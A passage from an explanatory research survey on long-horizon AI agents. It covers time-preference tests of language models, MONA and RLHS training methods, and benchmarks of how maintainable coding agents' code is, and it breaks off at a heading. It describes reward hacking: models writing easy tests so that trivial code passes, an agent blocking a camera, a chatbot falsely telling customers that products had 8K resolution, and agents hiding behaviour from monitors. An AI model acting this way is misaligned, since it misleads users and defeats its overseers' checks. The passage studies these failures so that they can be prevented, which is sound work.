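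Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, varied how much of a long task a model could learn from. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's work at a computer's command line, cutting off each example after a set number of tokens. They then gave every version eight attempts at each task in a standard test:

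| Tokens kept from each example | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 10 |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 22 |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 35 |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 51 |

The model trained on the shortest examples tended to stop too early. With longer examples, models more often recovered from their own errors, and successes of this kind rose from 61 to 83. With the longest examples, successful runs averaged 12.7 rounds of commands, up from 10.8 at the next length down. Dang and colleagues interpret this increase as the model carrying on unnecessarily.

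Their explanation is that the late parts of long tasks vary more, so a model needs more examples to learn from them. They got better results by training first on the short parts and then on the continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability. With half of the long examples, this raised successes from 110 to 122.

This experiment trained the model by imitation, without rewards. The short examples taught it nothing about the late stages of the work, but training didn't reward it for ignoring them. The test also ended when the task did, so it can't show whether longer examples would make an agent more careful about what happens afterwards.

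### Money now or later

Economists measure patience by asking people to choose between money now and more money later, and researchers have begun to give language models the same choice. In *EconEvals* (2025), a model chooses for a user between $100 today and another sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. If the model starts to prefer waiting a year when the later sum reaches about $110.50, its choices imply an annual interest rate of 10%. A separate test gives the model an interest rate to apply, which helps distinguish impatience from bad arithmetic.

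Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a questionnaire designed for people and a common formula for the present value $V$ of an amount $A$ after a delay of $D$ days:

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}$$

A higher $k$ means less patience. For people, $k$ was about 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $72 now. For the language models it was below 0.005, which makes the same payment worth at least $87. Asking the models to reason step by step made one with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

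Summarizing these answers with a single number may make them look more consistent than they are. Someone with consistent preferences is more willing to wait when the extra payment grows or the delay shrinks. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern.

Instructions to be patient also have uneven effects. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which question they would first choose to wait. They converted each answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so telling a model to be "future-oriented" instead of "present-oriented" could raise the factor by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. GPT-4o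 tended to be less patient when told to be future-oriented, and grok-3 gave the same answer every time.

The two models that followed the instruction also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. Saying that the decision-maker lived in Iran, Europe or the United States didn't change any model's answers systematically. The sums were only a few cents, so the results may not carry over to larger decisions.

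Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that some models choose a larger reward even when it would arrive after a deadline. They offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and sometimes added a deadline for receiving the money. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. A model that seems patient may therefore have failed to use the deadline. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

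None of these studies varied the length of training episodes, so they can't show whether short episodes make models impatient. They also didn't test whether models have goals that extend beyond the episode. A model's advice about a user's savings is weak evidence about whether it will write code that others can maintain.

### Where one model makes the choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also studied the internal activity of Qwen3-4B. One of their methods, activation patching, copies part of that activity from one run to another. If the model's choice then changes from the later payment to the earlier one, the copied part influences the choice. Four methods pointed to the middle and upper layers (17 to 35). One important component was the attention part of layer 24, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text.

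In these layers, representations of lengths of time formed groups ordered from seconds to centuries. Where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, a clear signal for either the sooner or the later option replaced this graded information.

The researchers could also influence the choice by adding a fixed pattern of activity to the network. Adding it at layer 22 made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times higher, but adding it more strongly made the model's writing worse. The preference was easiest to detect at layer 26, yet adding the pattern there had much less effect than at layer 22.

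The same layers also carried unrelated information about how reliable a chain of reasoning had been, so they are not dedicated to patience. This kind of control is a promising experiment but not yet a safeguard, because the results come from one small model and mostly from financial choices.

### Reward now, foresight from an overseer

Farquhar and colleagues change what training rewards instead of adjusting the finished model. Their method, MONA, is short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step $i$, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

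$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The approval takes the place of the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning adds up. The overseer can consult other people or spend weeks on research before she gives it.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored the tests on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score depended on how many of those tests it passed.

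If the problem is to recognise prime numbers, for example, the model could write ten correct tests that all use primes. Code that answers "yes" to everything would then pass. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to both these tests and a varied set, and honest code passes 60% of the varied tests. Adding the pass rate to the judge's score gives a total of 1.9 for the easy tests and 1.5 for the varied ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the whole total, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits that step with 0.9 in both cases.

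Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method. Ordinary training produced higher scores on tests the model wrote itself, but code from MONA-trained models did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so the improvement came from limiting how far back credit for passing was assigned. Models tried writing easy tests under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

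MONA removed the pressure against varied tests but didn't reward them either, which left the model's existing habits in place. The researchers had also told the model to behave like a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave much room for training. They suspect this instruction subtly affected what it learned.

### Blocking the camera

A second experiment used a small grid on which an agent can push two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, and the designers want the agent to stop at one. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then put both boxes in the hole. If the intended solution takes 8 steps and the trick takes 20, the intended solution scores 0.92 and the trick scores 1.80.

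Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the results from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent used the trick 91.5% of the time and the intended solution 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never used the trick and chose the intended solution 99.9% of the time.

These figures come from nearly ideal conditions. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already performed the task as intended, so the overseer knew the right solution in advance. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent performed less reliably unless training let it look several steps ahead, and looking too far ahead brought the trick back. Even with large errors, some intermediate distance gave good results, but a developer would find it hard to identify that distance if she couldn't recognise the trick when it appeared.

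In the third experiment, a model assessed loan applications. Ordinary training again taught it to get around a rule, while MONA did not.

### What MONA gives up

MONA works only against reward hacks that need several steps. In the programming task, the model could still write code that cheats the tests in a single step. Developers therefore have to divide the work into steps that an overseer can judge, and for a very capable system those steps might have to be short.

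An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating the move in advance would probably have scored it badly, so MONA would have discouraged it.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking and correct it, but warned that this would become less reliable as systems improved. An agent trained against a monitor may learn to hide what it does. MONA is meant for cases where a hidden failure would be worse than a loss of performance.

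Its designers had a different problem in mind, but it could also help with neglect, because an overseer could approve of the careful repair to the date-reading code before anyone has to maintain that code.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one trained on examples. The new overseer estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended solution and subtracted the chance that it belonged to the trick. In the best run, the agent never used the trick but found the intended solution only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned the task is unlikely to have learned the trick, so this result is weak evidence about whether imperfect overseers are safe.

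### When satisfied customers buy the wrong television

An overseer's foresight can also fail because the model has misled her. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who rates advice immediately must guess how it will turn out, so the model can raise her rating either by giving better advice or by making her too optimistic.

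Their main experiment used a shopping chatbot that could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about the features. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution. Her true utility was −1 if she bought a product that lacked what she needed, 0 if she bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. Buying a suitable television for $1,800 when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,500 gave a utility of 0.83.

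Liang and colleagues had a larger language model play the customer, compare two conversations and choose the one with better service. It saw only the conversations under immediate feedback, but under hindsight feedback it also saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the right resolution. The researchers call the hindsight version reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS.

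They trained the chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with two common algorithms. PPO has the model write new answers during training and scores them, while DPO uses a fixed collection of compared answers. Ratings here run from −1 to 1:

| Algorithm and feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

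During training with immediate feedback, ratings rose while true utility fell. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. After training with hindsight feedback, it said that none of the three did. Similar experiments with restaurant recommendations and online courses showed the same pattern.

PPO with hindsight still reached a true utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, without a larger model. The effects also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 44% before training, 43% after immediate feedback and 50% after hindsight feedback.

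### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and they could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
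|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, and only the outcome showed that one had given much worse advice. A company that relied on ratings collected at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

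These results are strong for the task studied but are weaker evidence about other tasks. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, with prepared chatbot answers and imaginary purchases. The chatbots were small and are now old, so more capable models might mislead customers less often or more skilfully. Language models supplied the training feedback, and people took part only in the tests.

A television's resolution is an unusually easy outcome to simulate because the product description already states it, whereas nobody can look up whether a career change will make someone happy. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

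Even an accurate simulation has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues calculate the largest error that can result from showing only the first $N$ steps of an outcome:

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at a step, and $\gamma$ is the customer's discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the error could be up to 3.1 after 10 steps but only up to 0.05 after 50. A simulation that stops when the television arrives won't include a fault that appears two years later.

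### Should the rater see the outcome?

In MONA the overseer may not use outcomes, whereas in RLHS the rater sees them. Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue that using outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking.

An experiment supports this. A frozen copy of a model finished the task, and its score served as the approval, replacing an overseer's prediction of how useful an action would be. The agent in training could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to steer the frozen model into completing the hack. In the programming task, the equivalent would be a separate model that writes the code, and the agent would still gain by giving that model ten easy tests.

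Liang and colleagues answer a different worry by noting that their simulator doesn't use the conversation to determine a product's features. Telling the customer that a television has 8K resolution can't give the simulated television 8K resolution, so the chatbot gains nothing from that lie once the rater sees the outcome. This holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as the chatbot's words don't affect those mistakes.

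But the chatbot's words affect what the simulated customer buys, because useful advice has to influence decisions. The customer therefore plays the same role in RLHS as the frozen model does in the MONA experiment. If a chatbot can steer her towards outcomes that look good to the rater but aren't, training will reinforce that. In the human study, for example, people who bought nothing received no further information. If training worked the same way, a chatbot could say that no product was suitable when one was, and the outcome would never reveal it.

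Both methods do reduce the model's influence over its own score, but in different places:

| What training rewards | Can the model gain by misleading the rater's forecast? | Can it gain by steering what happens next? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings given at once | Yes | No |
| Real results within the episode | No | Yes |
| MONA | Yes, one step at a time | No |
| RLHS | Much less | Yes, in the simulation |

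MONA and RLHS with simulated outcomes both score actions using forecasts, so the disagreement between them is smaller than it first appears. This version of RLHS doesn't lengthen the evaluation window, because nothing that happens to a real customer after the conversation changes the chatbot's score. In MONA, the forecast comes from an overseer who has seen the agent's action and perhaps its explanation, whereas in RLHS it comes from a simulator that hasn't read the chatbot's claims.

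This makes RLHS more suitable where the main danger is persuasive but false advice and the facts are easy to check, and MONA more suitable where an agent takes many actions and could arrange a result that looks good but that nobody intended. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA needs to be combined with other methods against single-step hacks. They rank approval based on simulated outcomes among the less safe kinds, but consider it better than approval based on real outcomes, because the agent can't learn to exploit anything that the simulator leaves out.

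Neither team tested both methods on the same task, but a coding project would be a good place to try. Under MONA, a programmer would judge how easy the repaired date code will be to extend. In a simulation, another model could add five more date formats to the code, with a count of how many break something. The coding agent would then learn to write code that this second model can extend, but human maintainers might not find that code easy to work with.

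## Benchmarks that make coding agents build on their own earlier work

Most tests of coding agents never require later changes to the code an agent writes. SWE-bench Verified, on which Golubev and colleagues tested their agent, takes its tasks from the histories of real projects, and each task starts from the code that human developers had written by then. If an agent fixes the date bug with a special case that passes the tests, the benchmark discards the fix, and the next task from that project starts from the developers' code. An agent that always added special cases could therefore score as well over hundreds of tasks as one that always reorganised the code.

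In 2026, several research groups published benchmarks in which agents build on code that an agent wrote. Their results conflict on whether working but untidy code makes later tasks harder.

### Programs that grow over several rounds

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for text. It then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version too closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it later.

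At each checkpoint, the agent gets the new requirements and its own files, but no record of its earlier reasoning. It never sees the tests. The requirements describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code.

An agent strictly solves a checkpoint if its program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and for every earlier one, so a single early mistake can make it fail all the later checkpoints. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, strictly solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). It solved 28.1% when only the new tests at each checkpoint were counted. No model solved any problem from start to finish.

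Orlanski and colleagues also measured how untidy the code became. Their first measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions (a function is a named block of code). Each function $f$ has a mass of

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

where $CC$ is the number of independent routes through the function and $SLOC$ is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten routes. Suppose a program has one function with 30 routes and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 routes and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 300 and the small ones have 160 between them, so erosion is 300/460, or 0.65. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

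Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by the model Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function read seven settings with seven pairs of nearly identical instructions, where a programmer would normally write one piece of code for all of them.

The researchers compared the agents' programs with 473 Python projects by human developers, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history:

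| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The growth rates are hard to compare because a step for an agent is a whole new feature, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled commits, which could contain one small correction or a year's work. The verbosity comparison also somewhat favours people, because the researchers based their list of wasteful patterns partly on code that agents had written.

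### Asking for tidier code

The instructions in the main experiment told agents to write a program that met the requirements and added, "That is all you need to do." Orlanski and colleagues also tried instructions that listed bad habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and needless checks. Each cell gives the result with the original instructions, then with the new ones:

| Model | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity |
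|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2%, 11.2% | 0.64, 0.42 | 0.46, 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7%, 9.2% | 0.51, 0.28 | 0.33, 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8%, 9.2% | 0.49, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.21 |

Erosion fell by a third to more than a half, which put two models below the human average. Much of the difference between agents and people may therefore come from what the researchers asked the agents to do. But code quality still usually declined as the programs grew, at about the same rate as before. The tidier code also worked no better, and GPT-5.5 solved 11 fewer checkpoints.

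Newer models have made little progress. GPT-6 Astra now has the highest strict score on *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the research. It scored 16.3%, solving three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. On the new tests alone, GPT-5.6 Sol has the best result, 32.1%. In its highest-scoring run, GPT-6 Astra had a verbosity of 0.16, lower than the human average, but an erosion of 0.56. The comparison with people is only rough, because the leaderboard now lists 205 wasteful patterns.

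### Untidy code and later failures

Agents did worse as the problems went on. The share of checkpoints at which their programs passed the most basic tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Untidy code could be the reason, but later checkpoints may be harder.

Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the proportion of tests passed at the next (−0.02) and only a weak correlation with the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). Program length correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50), but a long program can be harder to extend even if it is well organised. The benchmark provides good evidence that agents' code becomes untidier, but weak evidence that untidiness makes them fail.

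To separate a hard task from code that is hard to extend, researchers have to give an agent the same task with different starting code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*

### The same task from two starting points

The SWE-Maintain benchmark contains 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The task and the hidden tests are the same both times.

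One sequence comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of changes to files. The first task was to add a function that reads such a list from a piece of text. The developers had made the text behave like an open file, but the agent split it into lines, which removed the line endings, and failed the hidden tests. The second task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent passed when it started from the developers' code and treated the text like a file, but failed when it started from its own code and reused its faulty line-splitting.

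Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, each with two models, and compared 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, and the rate fell in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop.

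The gap grew to 14.0 points when the program also had to pass the tests for earlier tasks. The next table divides the pairs by whether the agent's own code passed those earlier tests before the agent began the new task. The last two columns give the percentage of attempts that ended with all tests passing.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from own code |
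|---|---|---|---|
| Failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Part of the gap in the first row comes from how it was measured, because an agent starting from failing code had to repair old faults that nobody had asked it to fix. But on the new task alone, these agents still scored 7.6 points lower than when they started from the developers' code.

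When the agent's code passed the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues then removed the few tasks that earlier changes had already solved, along with some they couldn't check. Agents now did 2.7 points better when building on their own code, though the data were compatible with a range from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. They conclude that agents mainly carry forward failing tests rather than code that is harder to maintain.

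### Faults that a single test would catch

If that conclusion is right, much of the 14-point gap has little to do with short evaluation windows. Averaged over the ten combinations, agents failed the first task about 57% of the time, and an ordinary benchmark would have counted those failures immediately. An agent that fails the first task resembles an executive who missed her target more than one who met it by cutting research. The ordinary benchmark misses the effect of that failure on later tasks, because it gives the agent fresh code for the next one.

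Agents can also break an earlier feature while working on a later one. SWE-Maintain hides its tests, so an agent can't use them to check for this. In many real projects, an agent could run the tests for finished work after every change, as Pan and colleagues recommend, so the losses might be smaller.

In 26% of cases, the failing tests involved missing names or functions that expected different inputs, so some of that code may have worked under a name the tests didn't recognise. But even when the inherited code ran and gave wrong results, agents' success rate on the new task was 4.4 percentage points lower than when they started from the developers' code.

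Another sequence, closer to the problem of the date repair, involves parse_crontab, a library that interprets schedules for repeated jobs. The first task was to make it work with Python 3, which had dropped a function that the library used. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task required. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code from the project's history, which relied on the developers' replacement, was then added to both versions. When the agent next had to let a range of weekdays end on Sunday, it succeeded starting from the developers' code but failed eight of ten tests starting from its own, because the added code used names that didn't exist there.

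Here the agent's choice did no visible harm until two tasks later. The example is somewhat artificial, though, because the developers had written the added code to fit their own version. Anyone adding it to the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing names at once.

### The trouble with comparing only working code

The finding that working code is no disadvantage comes from a third of the pairs, and these had easier tasks. Agents starting from the developers' code fully succeeded on 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the others. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the task is the same within each pair, but the result may not hold for harder work.

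The selection causes a more serious problem at the third task. Suppose an agent's first change works but is so badly organised that the agent fails the second task. Pan and colleagues would then count the third task among those that began with failing code, so the harm from badly organised code would appear in their results as an inherited failure. The third tasks that began with working code would come only from sequences in which the first change did no such damage.

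The changes in SWE-Maintain are also small. The developers' typical change affected 17 lines in one file, and 55 of the 200 later tasks didn't depend on the earlier ones. After one or two such changes, most of the project still has the structure people gave it. In SlopCodeBench, the agent writes the whole program and may extend it seven times, so a bad early decision has more chances to cause problems. Even in SWE-Maintain, the average gap on new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third, although inherited failures could explain the increase.

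In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did find a drawback to agent-written code that works. They took tasks from four existing benchmarks and deleted the contents of the functions involved. An agent then rewrote those functions, and the researchers kept only versions that passed all the existing tests without already solving the original task. Finally, the agent attempted that task twice, once starting from the rewritten code and once from the developers' code.

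In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents did worse with the rewritten code than with the developers' code, by up to 13.1 points. The average drop was about 4 points for fixing bugs, 6 for adding features and 8 for reorganising code. In 64% of the cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, the successful attempt used the developers' code.

Small changes in how the code checked inputs and handled errors predicted these differences better than standard measures of complexity and length, which mostly failed to explain them. For example, the developers' date function might report an error for an empty date, while the agent's version returns nothing. If no existing test uses an empty date, both versions pass, but a later feature that relies on the error will fail with the agent's version.

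The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pan and colleagues can rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point only when success means passing both the new and the earlier tests. On the new task alone, agents that started from their own working code did 1.1 points worse, and the data were compatible with a disadvantage of up to 3.8 points. That upper limit is close to the average disadvantage of 4 points that Patel and colleagues found for bug fixes. The 4-point figure may be somewhat too high, because the models could have seen the developers' versions of these public projects in training. Pan and colleagues raise the same concern about SWE-Maintain.

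For small repairs that pass the tests, the next agent's score therefore probably drops by a few points at most. The drop may be greater for larger changes, as Patel and colleagues found. Neither study gives much reason to blame untidiness itself, nor does the near-zero correlation in SlopCodeBench. Untested differences in behaviour are a more likely cause. No study has yet run the same late checkpoint from both an agent's code and well-organised human code after seven or eight rounds, when untidiness would have had the most time to do harm.

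### Longer histories

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer stretches of real development. Its 100 tasks cover an average of 233 days and 71 commits in a project's history. The agent starts with the earlier version and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests for the later one. In each round, one copy of the model studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another copy changes the code.

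After round $i$, the code receives a score $a_i$. It is 1 if the code passes as many tests as the developers' later version, 0 if it passes no more than at the start, and −1 if it passes none. The overall score is a weighted average:

$$e = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i}$$

Here $\gamma$ is normally 1 or more, unlike the discount factor in reinforcement learning, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, while another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The first agent leads by 0.60 to 0.57 when $\gamma$ is 1, but the second leads by 0.67 to 0.60 when $\gamma$ is 2.

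The rankings of real models changed in the same way. As $\gamma$ rose, GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models moved down, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models moved up. Chen and colleagues suspect that the companies train their models differently, but had no information about the training. A model could also do better in later rounds simply because it works slowly, without giving more weight to later results.

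Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked. Only two, both from the Claude Opus series, did so in more than half. Agents were not allowed to run the tests themselves, which probably made breakages more common.

On the tasks they solved, the models changed fewer lines than the developers had. The programs in SlopCodeBench were bloated by contrast, which suggests that agents write more concisely when people have already organised the project. The models' code still scored worse on a standard index of maintainability. Like SlopCodeBench, SWE-CI has no matching runs that start from human code, so it can't show whether the agents' earlier changes made the later rounds harder.

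Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a much larger comparison in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. They will select issues from a collection of 628,000 reported in 450 open-source projects, using only fixes from before 2021 to avoid code written with AI. For each issue, they will restore the project to its state before the developers' fix and have an agent write its own. Software tools will then compare the two fixes for signs of poor quality, such as duplication and excessive complexity. The study is a registered report, which means the researchers published their methods and hypotheses before collecting results. They expect quality to decline faster with agents but have no findings yet.

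Even the finished study won't show what happens when agents build on their own work, because each fix will start from human code. Coppola and colleagues will estimate a project's history under agents by adding up the differences between each agent fix and the developers' version. If each of 100 agent fixes contains two more faults than the developers' version, the simulated project ends up with 200 extra faults. In a real project, a later fix might remove some of these faults or make them worse, which is why the researchers call their method a "first-order approximation."

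### Why the benchmarks can't identify the cause

These benchmarks measure consequences that a short evaluation window misses, but they don't show that short windows in training caused those consequences. All of them tested finished models, and none varied the delay before rewards during training. An agent might leave a fault behind because it couldn't solve the task, or write an oversized function because it learned from human code full of them. Instructions also matter, since adding a list of bad habits to the prompt more than halved GPT-5.5's erosion without further training.

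A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks. One copy would receive its reward when it submitted its code, and the other only after a second agent had tried to extend the copy's code. If the copy with the delayed reward left fewer problems behind in SWE-Maintain, the longer evaluation window would be the likely reason. Like the change in accounting rules used in research on vesting, this experiment would alter the timing of the reward while leaving the work the same.

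The benchmarks also leave out the people who maintain software. Patel and colleagues considered having human programmers extend the agents' code, but would have needed to recruit many of them. A 240-line function that barely slows an agent down could hold a person up for an afternoon. The hours people spend on such code are more likely to appear in the records of companies that use coding agents.

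## Long-term outcomes of AI systems in use

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging adds it to the project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

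### Twice as many changes to the code

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, they estimated the gain at 1.46 times.

Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The gain averaged 22% over all the months after adoption in the researchers' preferred comparison. Two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

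The extra code didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within seven days of merging AI-written code than after merging other code. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than busy repairing mistakes.

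The trouble with the date repair described earlier begins when someone adds another format, so these checks would miss most of it. The search for later fixes covered at most 14 days and counted only fixes by the original author, which excluded repairs a maintainer made to a colleague's code a year later. He and colleagues had no records of defects, service failures or how hard the code was to maintain.

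The company also changed how it checked code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Less human review may have let through more quick repairs that caused problems only after the study ended.

### From lines of code to downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several stages. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the public part of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

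| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted lines of code would think that output had risen seventeenfold, while one who counted releases, the finished versions that users can install, would see a rise of 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$ and people do the same amount of work at the next, the next stage's output is multiplied by

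$$\left[\theta A^{-3} + (1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

The exponents follow from the estimate of how poorly extra code substitutes for human effort. $\theta$ measures how much the next stage depends on the material it receives. If $\theta$ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten, or even having unlimited code, raises output by only about 26%, because people still have to check the code.

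The release figures may understate the effect, which was still growing at the end of the period. They cover only developers who had published releases in the weeks before adopting AI. They also vary by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for OpenAI's Codex.

Demand for the new software has grown even less. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but no increase in the apps' total use during their first three months, as measured by ratings or downloads. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more than three months to find them. This part of the study also has no comparison group, because nobody can observe the same app stores without AI.

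Neither study measures whether the software people use works better or costs less to maintain over several years. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out most software that companies build for themselves. The first study includes this in-house software but doesn't measure its value to the company.

The tools changed while researchers were measuring their effects. Developers at the company in the first study produced more the longer they used AI, perhaps because they learned to use it or because the models improved. He et al. tried to separate the two explanations by looking for jumps in output after major model releases, but a fake release date in August 2025 produced as large a jump as the real ones, so the test could not distinguish them. Demirer et al. credit better models for most of the later gains among early users of Claude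 Code, because output rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5.

### Nineteen days without a model

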